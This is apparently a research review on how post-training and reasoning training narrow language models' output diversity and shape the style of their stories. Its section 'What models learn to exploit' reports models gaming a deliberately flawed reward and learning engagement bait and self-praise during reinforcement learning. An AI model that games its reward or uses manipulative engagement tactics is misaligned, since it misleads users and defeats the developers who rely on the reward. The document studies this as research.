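*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* provides the most detailed measurements. It tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. It drew 16 responses per prompt from each version, with 500 prompts for most tasks. Reasoning traces were removed before measurement, so the results describe only what a user would read.

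All 13 versions come from the same base model, which is one of them. The other 12 belong to three lineages:

- **Think** has three stages. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces and responses from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO used about 200,000 pairs. The last stage was a version of GRPO with no penalty for leaving the reference model.
- **Instruct** has the same three stages but learns to respond without a trace. Its SFT began from the Think model that had just finished SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
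- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their rewards covered mathematics, code, precise instructions or a general mixture, and two of the six trained for longer.

The main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance in meaning between all pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if the responses all mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The calculation is similar to the one Jiang and colleagues used.

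The Vendi score turns the same distances into an effective number of different responses. If 16 stories consisted of four unrelated stories repeated four times each, the score would be 4. The researchers also measured how varied the wording was and how often the responses contradicted each other.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored. The figures for Instruct's SFT stage compare it with the base model, although that stage started from Think.

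| Lineage and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| RL-Zero, stories | – | – | 0 | 100% |

Most of the loss of diversity in the Think lineage happened while the model was learning to imitate other models, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then restored a little diversity on average, mainly in code and summaries, but none in stories.

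Reinforcement learning can still reduce the variety of a model's responses to the problems it rewards. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Instruct lineage lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage. The Think lineage lost no more diversity, but by then it had only 30% of the base model's left. The researchers suggest that training without a penalty let the Think model return to kinds of response that SFT and DPO had suppressed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that diversity should instead have fallen, because nothing opposed the pressure to collapse. The Think model's four-point recovery is too small to count against either view, given only one training run per lineage.

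### Better stories, but fewer kinds of them

GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's stories with those of the base model.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Effective number of stories, out of 16 | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
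| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

The final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons, but their 16 stories amounted to only 2.6 different ones. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety and wrote no better than it did.

A user might not notice the repetition at first, because the wording became more varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, lexical diversity in the Think lineage's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell. The stories also went on contradicting each other about as often as the base model's did. Sixteen stories can have different sentences and details and still share much the same plot. (Some names and images recur as well.)

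The pattern was similar on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values. The base model gave the equivalent of 4.6 different responses and the final Think model 1.6, yet the judge preferred the Think model 94% of the time. Losing variety could matter more in answers about moral dilemmas than in story plots, although the measure doesn't show which opinions disappeared.

Some of the lost variety was probably worthless. Base models drift off topic, and 16 stories that drift in different directions will look very diverse. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated real narrowing from the removal of mistakes by measuring diversity among correct responses only. By this measure, about 83% of the Think lineage's loss remained on IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy the same precise instructions, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval,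 a programming test.

Stories have no such filter. IFEval is the closest of these tasks to open-ended writing, so much of the loss of variety in stories is probably real too, but nobody can calculate the share from these results. If readers marked which of the base model's stories were acceptable, researchers could measure the variety among those alone.

The measure works less well on long texts. The stories averaged about 700 words, but the model that compared their meanings processes only the first 384 tokens of each by default. Unless the researchers changed that setting, the scores mostly reflect how the stories begin.

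### Why RL-Zero kept its variety

The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training changed them little. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Since training barely improved their mathematics, it probably had little effect on their fiction either. Their results are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety.

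One of the six, the model that trained longest on code, did improve greatly on HumanEval, from under 20% to about 66%. Its stories stayed as varied as the base model's (both scored 6.9) and won 49% of comparisons. This is better evidence that RLVR can work without changing a model's stories much. However, on another programming test it improved only from 23.9% to 25.4%, so it may mainly have learned the answer format that HumanEval requires.

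The 93% average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, semantic diversity fell by 44–51% in three of the six models. The model with general rewards lost the most, and it was also the only one of the six to improve clearly on Alpaca, winning 77% of comparisons with the base model. These results only partly fit the theory that variety shrinks on the kinds of request that earn rewards. The loss in the model with general rewards fits, but the effective number of responses on Alpaca hardly changed, from 2.2 to 2.0, and the other two models lost almost as much diversity even though their responses improved little or got worse.

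### Removing the reasoning trace

A thinking model might repeat itself because it makes the same plan each time. To test this, the researchers ran the Think models with an empty reasoning trace.

Turning thinking off made the final model's stories only slightly more varied. Semantic diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.245, about 13% of the way back to the base model, and the effective number of stories rose from 2.6 to 2.8. The win rate fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The researchers think the reasoning trace may impose a narrative template. If so, the template accounts for only a small part of the repetition. Most of the repetition comes from the weights and remains when a user turns thinking off.

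The researchers conclude that removing the trace doesn't restore diversity on any task, but in their figures it restored much of the lost diversity on some summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one of two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. Quality fell sharply in both cases. On the news articles, the model beat the reference summaries 98% of the time with a trace but only 50% of the time without one. The extra variety may therefore come largely from summaries that are bad in different ways. The model was also never trained to respond after an empty trace, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of the drop in quality.

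Variety across responses is also different from variety within one. Haase and colleagues found that a thinking model listed fewer uses for a bottle in each response. But a model could give short lists that differ every time, or long lists that are always the same.

### The data or the method?

Some earlier researchers blamed DPO for the loss of diversity, while others blamed SFT or reinforcement learning. The Olmo results make it doubtful that any one method is generally to blame. Think and Instruct went through the same three methods in the same order, but SFT left Think much less diverse than Instruct, and DPO reduced Instruct's diversity far more than Think's.

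The researchers attribute this to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which probably respond to many requests in similar ways. A model that imitates them learns a narrow range of responses, so DPO has little variety left to remove. Instruct's broader examples restored some variety, but DPO then removed most of it.

This is plausible, but the two lineages differ in more than the number of teachers. Only one was trained on responses with reasoning traces, and the mix of subjects also differed. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the base model on the same two teachers' final responses with the traces removed. If the stories became just as repetitive, the narrow choice of teachers would be the cause, but if they stayed more varied, learning to reason would be part of the cause.

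Instruct also cannot serve as a baseline without reasoning training, because its SFT started from a thinking model. The two lineages each kept 37% of the base model's diversity in stories, but both had been trained to imitate the same reasoning traces. Comparing thinking models with ordinary ones would require a model trained only on ordinary responses from the start.

The training data also seems to affect the final level of variety less than it affects how variety changes during training. In the Instruct lineage, broader examples delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it, and the researchers suspect that only changing the training objective would raise the final level.

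These results all come from one model family at one size. The researchers treat the judge's verdicts on quality as supplementary, and a story can be better than a base model's without being good. The sampling settings probably had little effect. The base model's stories were slightly more diverse at its recommended settings (0.588 instead of 0.540), so the comparison may understate the loss of diversity a little.

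### Rewarding variety directly

If the objective causes the loss of diversity, developers can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely writes. In the earlier example, a model solved a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by diagram 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, an extra reward of 0.1 × ln(9), or about 0.22, for the diagram would make the ideal model use both approaches equally often. The researchers report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

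Another method divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. It would produce two stories with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 about 56% and 44% of the time, instead of 88% and 12%.

Neither formula measures how similar the stories are. A developer can reward variety directly by adding a bonus for being different from the other attempts in the group. Suppose four stories all get a quality score of 7, and three are about lighthouses. The lighthouse stories are 0.1 apart from each other and 0.8 from the fourth. If the bonus is a story's average distance from the other three, each lighthouse story gets 0.33 and the fourth gets 0.8. Without the bonus, GRPO would give all four stories an advantage of zero, but with it the fourth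 gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58.

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so even a tiny bonus has the full effect when quality is tied. An incoherent story would also earn the bonus for being unlike its neighbours, so the bonus is safe only if the quality score reliably penalises incoherence.

*DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards diversity within a group of attempts. It also divides the reasoning trace into explicit planning steps and makes the attempts branch during planning, choosing the branches by how much diversity they add. This makes sense if stories resemble each other mostly because they follow the same plan, since rewording a finished draft won't change its plot. Cao and colleagues report much greater diversity on creative writing benchmarks without a loss of quality, and better results than existing methods.

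### Finding responses the model rarely writes

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) try, without rewarding variety, to make the model produce good responses that it would almost never attempt by itself, since reinforcement learning can't reinforce responses that never appear.

Each training request comes with a weighted list of criteria, and a language model marks which ones a response meets. The method looks for important criteria that the attempts keep missing, ranking them by weight times the number of failures. A criterion with weight 5 that six attempts miss scores 30, ahead of one with weight 8 that two attempts miss. The method adds the top few criteria to the prompt as hints, samples more responses, and keeps only those that score better than the average attempt without hints. Training then makes these responses more likely without the hints, with most of the emphasis on words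 the model would otherwise have been unlikely to choose. The method uses hints only in the early part of training.

Training on criteria with hints raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a creative writing test from 64.9 to 71.0. Training on the same kind of criteria without hints produced a score 6.0 points lower, so it hardly improved creative writing. In a smaller study with the 4-billion-parameter model, a language model compared sets of six responses to the same prompt and scored the trained model's sets 5.8% higher for diversity than the original model's.

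The gain in diversity is small, but it is unusual for quality to improve without any loss of diversity. The entropy of the larger model's predictions on writing rose from 0.9 to 3.5 while the model was receiving hints and fell after the hints stopped. Entropy can rise without the stories becoming more different from one another, so the direct comparison of responses is better evidence. Hou and colleagues ran all of these experiments in non-thinking mode, so the results don't show whether the method would make a thinking model's plans more varied.

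### Borrowing variety from the base model

The base version of Olmo 3 wrote poor stories. Its trained versions wrote better ones, but they were more repetitive. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to try to combine the base version's variety with the trained versions' quality.

The researchers first have a base model and its Instruct version write each training text together. The Instruct model supplies punctuation and easily predicted words, while the base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible. Special markers enclose the base model's passages. The researchers then fine-tune the Instruct model on 12,000 of these texts, three for each of 4,000 writing requests from the Tülu 3 data. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and runs without the base model.

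The table compares five Instruct models before and after this training. A reward model scored writing quality from 1 to 10, and GPT-5-mini scored the stories' relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5.

| Model | Effective number of stories | Semantic diversity | Writing quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 → 4.7 | 0.31 → 0.46 | 5.9 → 6.7 | 4.0 → 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7 → 4.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 | 6.2 → 6.4 | 4.3 → 3.8 |
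| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 0.25 → 0.30 | 5.8 → 6.3 | 4.9 → 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 → 3.9 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 6.6 → 6.9 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.5 → 3.3 | 0.25 → 0.30 | 7.4 → 6.3 | 4.8 → 4.0 |

The effective number of stories rose for all five models, but relevance fell for all of them, so some of the new variety may come from stories that depart from the request. The two Qwen3 models are the most recent of the five. The smaller one lost a little semantic diversity, and the larger one lost more than a point of writing quality.

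The markers seem to protect quality more than they add variety. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same texts without markers still reached a semantic diversity of 0.44. But without markers, Qwen2.5-7B's coherence score fell from 3.8 to 3.0.

Human readers found the stories more creative but not clearly more varied. For each of 50 prompts, three annotators compared five short stories from each version of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the new version as more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and as more diverse in 57.4%. The diversity result could be due to chance, even though semantic diversity had risen 48% on the automatic measure. The annotators agreed so little about quality that the researchers left it out of the human results.

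Sahu and colleagues also used their method as preparation for reasoning training. They applied GRPO on mathematics problems to two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with the extra fine-tuning and one without. On MATH, both versions gained 3.5 points. On AMC, a set of competition problems that neither version had trained on, the more varied version gained 5.0 points and the ordinary one 0.6. A model that tries more approaches may find more correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward. Measuring the variety of both models' stories before and after this training would directly test whether RLVR narrows fiction, including in a model that starts with plenty of variety.

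## Does reasoning training leave a recognisable style?

Stories with different plots can still share a style if they reuse the same kinds of phrase and image. In early 2025, readers thought they recognised such a style in R1's fiction and complained that it relied on a few images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers, voids and heartbeats.

In the 2025 post *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist catalogued habits that R1 shared with an unreleased OpenAI model for writing fiction. Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, singles out the "eyeball kick", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy phrase that grabs the reader's attention. Ginsberg's own "hydrogen jukebox" is an example, an unexpected pairing of two words. One such phrase can make a poem memorable, but R1 filled its stories with them.

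Readers could judge OpenAI's model by only one story. Every's *Can AI Write Creatively?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" and posted the 1,172-word result. In the story, Thursday "tastes of almost-Friday" and the constraints of the request hum like a server farm at midnight. The story deeply moved some readers, while others dismissed it as trash.

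### Two models with the same habits

The resemblance between R1's and OpenAI's stories is weak evidence about reasoning training. Altman described OpenAI's model only as good at creative writing, so it may not have been a reasoning model. Some of the shared imagery may also come from the topic, since *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* points out that every piece of R1's fiction that went viral was about AI, as was OpenAI's story.

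Ordinary models have many of the same habits. In 2024, before R1 existed, Walsh and colleagues found that AI-generated poems favour words such as "heart", "echo" and "whisper" (cited in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, 2025). GPT-4.1, which doesn't think first, used similes in all 100 of its texts in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025). In *Dark & Stormy* (2025), models wrote entries for a contest that rewards terrible opening sentences. The contest invites excess, but both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, a thinking model, used more similes and metaphors than human entrants.

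The overlap also extends well beyond two models. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), 11 models gave 1,219 poems the title "The Weight of Light". *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creativity tasks are more alike than different people's answers.

R1's style doesn't depend on a reasoning trace either. In March 2025 DeepSeek released V3-0324, an update to its ordinary model, which writes without a reasoning trace. China Daily (2025) reported that the model's Chinese writing had moved closer to R1's, and DeepSeek listed this among the improvements. The update also raised the model's AIME score from 39.6 to 59.4, so training on reasoning may have helped to change the style.

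GPT-5, another thinking model, acquired almost the opposite reputation, with many users calling it "colder" than GPT-4o. But in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, readers who didn't know which model wrote each text gave GPT-5 about 69% of their votes for empathy. A model's reputation for a style can therefore be a poor guide to what readers notice when they read blind.

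### Measuring the style of matched models

The same study measured some features of the stories directly. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, but R1's were about as long as V3's, so short sentences aren't a general mark of thinking models. The wording of the thinking models' stories was, however, harder for a Llama model to predict. Eyeball kicks would make wording less predictable, but so would any unusual detail, including a good one.

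Training can make a model's sentences shorter or longer, depending on the method. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares methods for making Qwen3-8B's responses more unusual. The model's sentences averaged 5.4 words after training with a variant of GRPO and 20.9 words after training with the paper's own method.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through the stages of its instruction training. Each version was given the openings of human-written stories and wrote the rest, which the researchers compared with the real endings. The table shows their results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. The first measure compares the styles of whole collections of endings, using numerical representations designed to ignore content. The last is the variation in how far the topic moves from one sentence to the next, which is high when a writer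 dwells on something and then jumps to something else.

| Version | Distance from human style | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | Unevenness of topic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human endings | – | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 | 0.096 |
| After SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.081 |

Nearly all of the change in style came before RLVR. The prompt may explain part of the first change, from the base model to the next version, because the base model received only the story while the later versions also received an instruction. The final model wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a public website, although the human endings differed greatly between the two sources.

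The endings also became less emotional. Conflict appeared in 47% of sentences in the base model's endings and 7.5% in the final model's, compared with about 20% in the human ones. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human endings. Conflict and surprise were also less common in the ordinary Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 than in their base versions, so this decline can happen without training a model to think first.

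These results don't necessarily contradict the complaints about overwrought prose, because a story can be full of striking metaphors while little happens between the characters. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the endings felt flat, and an opening by a human author probably restrains a model's own style.

### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) studied the names, places and jobs that recur in stories by language models. They collected 20,000 stories by giving each of four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. Another model extracted the settings and the characters' first names and professions. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least two models used, then used a statistical method to find a cutoff between the most common words and the rest.

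This left 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The others were Mara, Elara, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between models, but their counts for individual words show large ones. The table gives uses per million words.

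| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

All four models set stories in lighthouses, but three of them each tend to use a different name, and Claude rarely uses any of the three. The 88.3% includes every story that contains any of the 11 words, so it combines a setting common to all four models with names that are each used mostly by one model.

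To find the source of the words, Hamilton and Mimno first checked 2,700 contemporary novels and 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit. The words were rare in both. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify fiction in Olmo 3's public training data and counted the words in the stories from each training stage.

"Elara" appeared 1.2 times per million words in the pre-training fiction and 108 times in the fiction used for later training. "Elias" rose from 4.0 to 52.7. The models therefore probably picked up the names during the later stages, although they use them far more often than the names appear even in that data. The lighthouse is harder to explain because its frequency rose only from 4.6 to 10.1.

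In the later training stages, at least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. Hamilton and Mimno therefore emphasise preference data in their summary, and they think all current models probably use such data. But there were so many more SFT stories that they made up about 70% of those containing at least one of the words (2,092, against 548 for DPO and 370 for reinforcement learning).

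For DPO, they also counted only the preferred response in each pair. If "Elias" is just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't particularly train the model to favour it. Counting the name in both preferred and rejected stories would be an easy check.

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the pattern. They suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in Olmo's training stories, so that harmless tales about lighthouse keepers remain. They leave this idea for future work.

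The study can't show whether reasoning training contributed, because all four models come from families trained to reason. The 13 versions of Olmo 3 in the research on output diversity would make a better comparison. Counting the 11 words in their stories would show when Elara and the lighthouse became common.

### What models learn to exploit

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether thinking affects how a model exploits flaws in its reward. They repeated the reinforcement learning on the thinking and non-thinking versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but deliberately added a flaw to the reward. Any response containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus of 6.81 points, half the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. The table shows how many responses contained the word.

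| Training step | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model learned to use the word sooner, even though the word was rarer in its attempts at the start. At the starting rates, a group of eight attempts would contain the word at least once about 22% of the time for the non-thinking model and 8% for the thinking model. Both models ended up using the word almost every time. Each had only one run, so the difference in timing could be partly luck.

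Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits they had not deliberately introduced. They compared each model's responses to AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench before and after the normal reinforcement learning, and measured four features. Two of these were "engagement bait", which means ending with an offer or question designed to keep the user talking, and self-praise, which includes phrases such as "Here is a comprehensive response".

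| Change during reinforcement learning | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses ending with engagement bait | +17.6 percentage points | +23.2 percentage points |
| Responses containing self-praise | +11.4 percentage points | +21.7 percentage points |

They conclude that non-thinking models exploit surface features while thinking models turn to subtler ones. But all four habits became more common in both models, so the difference is one of degree. It is largest for self-praise, which increased nearly twice as much with thinking, and smaller for engagement bait. The experiment also used general requests, and bullet points and offers of further help have little place in a short story. It suggests that thinking can change which habits a reward encourages, but doesn't show that thinking produces ornate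 fiction.

### Three possible sources

The best-documented source of a verbal habit is a reward model that scores it highly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks that did and did not mention the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned them.

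The reward applied only to responses in the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins became more common in those responses during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in other responses. A preference for one kind of metaphor can therefore spread well beyond the requests for which it was rewarded.

A similar process could explain the eyeball kicks. OpenAI's models rated Heilig's pseudo-literary nonsense highly, and The Star reports that he is concerned such preferences could pass from one version to the next as models judge each other's work. Developers can also design a reward to discourage the habit. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on long stories by small models, includes a scoring guide that penalises prose with so many metaphors that it is hard to read. Training two copies of the same model, one with that penalty and one without, would show how much of the style depends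 on the reward.

Imitation can then carry a habit into other models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, and that model mentioned them too, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Olmo 3's thinking model learned from only two teacher models, so it could easily have picked up phrases they often use. But a few shared teachers can't explain everything. Models differ in the character names they use most, which suggests separate influences. *StoryScope* (2026) also found differences in narrative choices such as plot structure and the order of events. Using these choices alone, its classifier scored 68.4% at distinguishing six sources of stories, compared with about 17% for guessing.

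The remaining possibility is that habits carry over from the reasoning traces, which clearly happens in some cases. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that when Mistral added long reasoning traces to a chat model's training data, the model's science and mathematics scores improved, but its replies filled up with reflection, inner monologue and backtracking. That style is easy to recognise, but it sounds like someone thinking aloud and has little in common with R1's metaphors.

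Traces could still encourage ornate prose indirectly. R1's notes for its goldfish poem included a list of possible images, and a model that collects a dozen images before it starts writing may try to use them all. This would produce the crammed effect that readers noticed in R1. If so, the same model should write plainer stories with thinking turned off. V3-0324 learned R1's style without writing such notes, but the notes may still have helped to create that style in R1.

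## How could the effect of reasoning training be separated from general capability gains?

If a new thinking model's stories score higher than its predecessor's, reasoning training is one of several possible explanations. Researchers can test these explanations by removing parts of the setup, such as the reasoning trace or the judge, because each explanation predicts a different result.

### Five explanations for a better story

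| Explanation | What happened | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable planning and revision | Solving mathematics problems taught the model to plan and revise, and it now does the same with stories | The improvement disappears when the model writes without a trace |
| Elicitation | The model could already plan a story, and training made it do so more often | A few example traces work about as well as reinforcement learning |
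| General capability | The new model knows more and understands requests better | The improvement remains with thinking off, and follows scores on other benchmarks |
| Writing data or rewards | The developer also trained the model on stories, or rewarded stories that people like | The improvement appears only at that stage of training |
| Judge bias | The style changed in a way that LLM judges reward | The improvement disappears when people compare the stories blind |

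In mathematics, a good deal of evidence suggests that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* summarises earlier research in which models trained with reinforcement learning did no better than their base models when both had many attempts at each problem. In other experiments, training on a single example, or even with random rewards, produced most of the usual gain in Qwen models. To run a similar test for fiction, researchers could have the base and trained models each write 16 stories per prompt and ask readers to compare the best story from each set. If the trained model's advantage disappears, the base model could already write stories that good, only less often.

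NC-Bench's *AI-isms* leaderboard lists GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning off lowers its overall score from 93.2% to 84.3%, but its creative writing score only from 91.2% to 90.9%. GPT-5.4 Mini shows the same pattern. By this measure, GPT-5.4's writing skill hardly depends on the reasoning trace, which counts against transferable planning. The scores can't separate the other explanations, because the same weights hold both the model's general knowledge and whatever it learned from stories.

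The best evidence on the effect of writing data and rewards comes from models saved between training stages. R1's chat scores, for example, rose most when DeepSeek added preference rewards.

A thinking model's improvement might come partly from better plans, partly from its writing data and partly from a biased judge, so a useful experiment has to measure how much each contributes.

### One base model, trained several ways

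The experiment should start from one base model, preferably with public training data, so that researchers know how many stories and reasoning traces it has seen. A short round of SFT then teaches it to respond with and without a reasoning trace. The examples for the two modes should contain the same final responses. Otherwise the model may write better in one mode because the examples for that mode were better written.

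The researchers make four copies of this starting model and give each a different kind of reinforcement learning:

- RLVR on mathematics and code, with thinking on
- RLVR on the same problems, with thinking off
- rewards for well-liked open-ended responses, with thinking on
- the same open-ended rewards, with thinking off

All five models, including the starting one, then write stories for the same new prompts in both modes, giving ten sets of stories. Bhaskar and colleagues' matched pairs come closest to this design, but the study had one run of each model and relied on LLM judges to evaluate the stories.

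The trained copies have had more training than the starting model, so some of their advantage could come from extra practice at producing complete responses. Training another copy for just as long with random rewards would measure that effect.

A comparison of thinking and non-thinking models can't hold both compute and the number of training attempts equal. If a trace and a story take 700 tokens each, the thinking model generates twice as many tokens per attempt. It therefore uses more compute when both models get the same number of attempts, while the non-thinking model gets twice as many attempts to learn from when compute is equal. Researchers should report both comparisons. When testing the trained models, they could also let the non-thinking model write two stories and choose between them, since that takes about as much compute as one story with a trace.

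Responses should be about equally long, because readers and judges may mistake length for quality. The prompts can ask for 500 words, and the researchers can exclude stories that miss that target by more than 10%. They need to report how many stories this removes from each set, because if one model often runs over the limit on complicated plots, readers would see fewer of those stories.

Finally, the researchers should repeat every training run several times with different random seeds. Having many readers rate the stories from one run could measure their quality precisely, but it wouldn't show whether another run with the same settings would produce better or worse stories.

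### An example with invented scores

The scores in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each score is the percentage of blind comparisons in which readers prefer a model's story to one that the starting model wrote with thinking off. The starting model with thinking off scores 50 by definition.

| Reinforcement learning | Mode during training | Score with thinking off | Score with thinking on |
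|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50 | 53 |
| RLVR | Thinking off | 53 | 55 |
| RLVR | Thinking on | 52 | 57 |
| Open-ended rewards | Thinking off | 62 | 63 |
| Open-ended rewards | Thinking on | 59 | 66 |

A developer who compared the starting model with thinking off to the RLVR model with thinking on would see a 7-point improvement and might credit it all to mathematics training. The other scores can be used to split those 7 points into three parts. S is the starting model and T is a model trained with thinking on.

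| Effect | Definition | RLVR | Open-ended rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the trace before reinforcement learning | S on − S off | 53 − 50 = 3 | 53 − 50 = 3 |
| Effect of training when the model can't think first | T off − S off | 52 − 50 = 2 | 59 − 50 = 9 |
| Change in the value of the trace | (T on − T off) − (S on − S off) | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Total | T on − S off | 7 | 16 |

With these numbers, a few example traces produced 3 of the 7 points before any reinforcement learning, as elicitation predicts. Another 2 points remain when the model writes without a trace, which would fit a general gain in capability. Only the last 2 suggest that training on mathematics made the model better at planning stories.

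Comparing the two models trained and tested with thinking on gives the effect of the kind of reward. The model trained with open-ended rewards scored 66 and the other scored 57, a difference of 9 points.

The open-ended models also show why one control isn't enough. The model trained with thinking scores only 4 points higher than the one trained without it when each writes in its own mode (66 against 62). Turning thinking off lowers its score by 7 points, to 59, but this drop overstates the value of the trace, because part of it arises from training with thinking, which left the model a weaker writer without it.

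Measuring judge bias takes one more calculation. Suppose an LLM judge scores the same stories and gives the RLVR model 71 with thinking on, with the starting model again at 50. The improvement is 21 points by the judge's scores and 7 by the readers', so the judge overstates the improvement by 14 points.

Small effects like these need many comparisons. Readers could directly compare the trained model's stories written with and without thinking, then do the same for the starting model. The change in the value of the reasoning trace is roughly the difference between the two models in how often readers prefer the story written with thinking. With 400 comparisons per model, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points and the difference has one of about 3.5, which is too large to detect a 2-point change. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point takes about 5,000 comparisons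 per model.

Readers in the study of psychological depth earned $100 for judging 60 pairs of stories. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $17,000. Researchers would need more than 10,000, because several votes on the same two stories provide less information than votes on different ones, but the cost is small next to that of training the models.

### Why switching thinking off isn't a clean control

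The example uses the score with thinking off to measure the effect of everything except the trace. This works only if the model stops reasoning when thinking is off, and experiments in mathematics suggest that it may not.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in non-thinking mode. The model's accuracy in that mode on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, but its responses also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The original model could already reach 0.74 in thinking mode, so the training may have taught it little new mathematics and mostly led it to use its existing thinking habits in non-thinking mode. The researchers call this thinking leakage.

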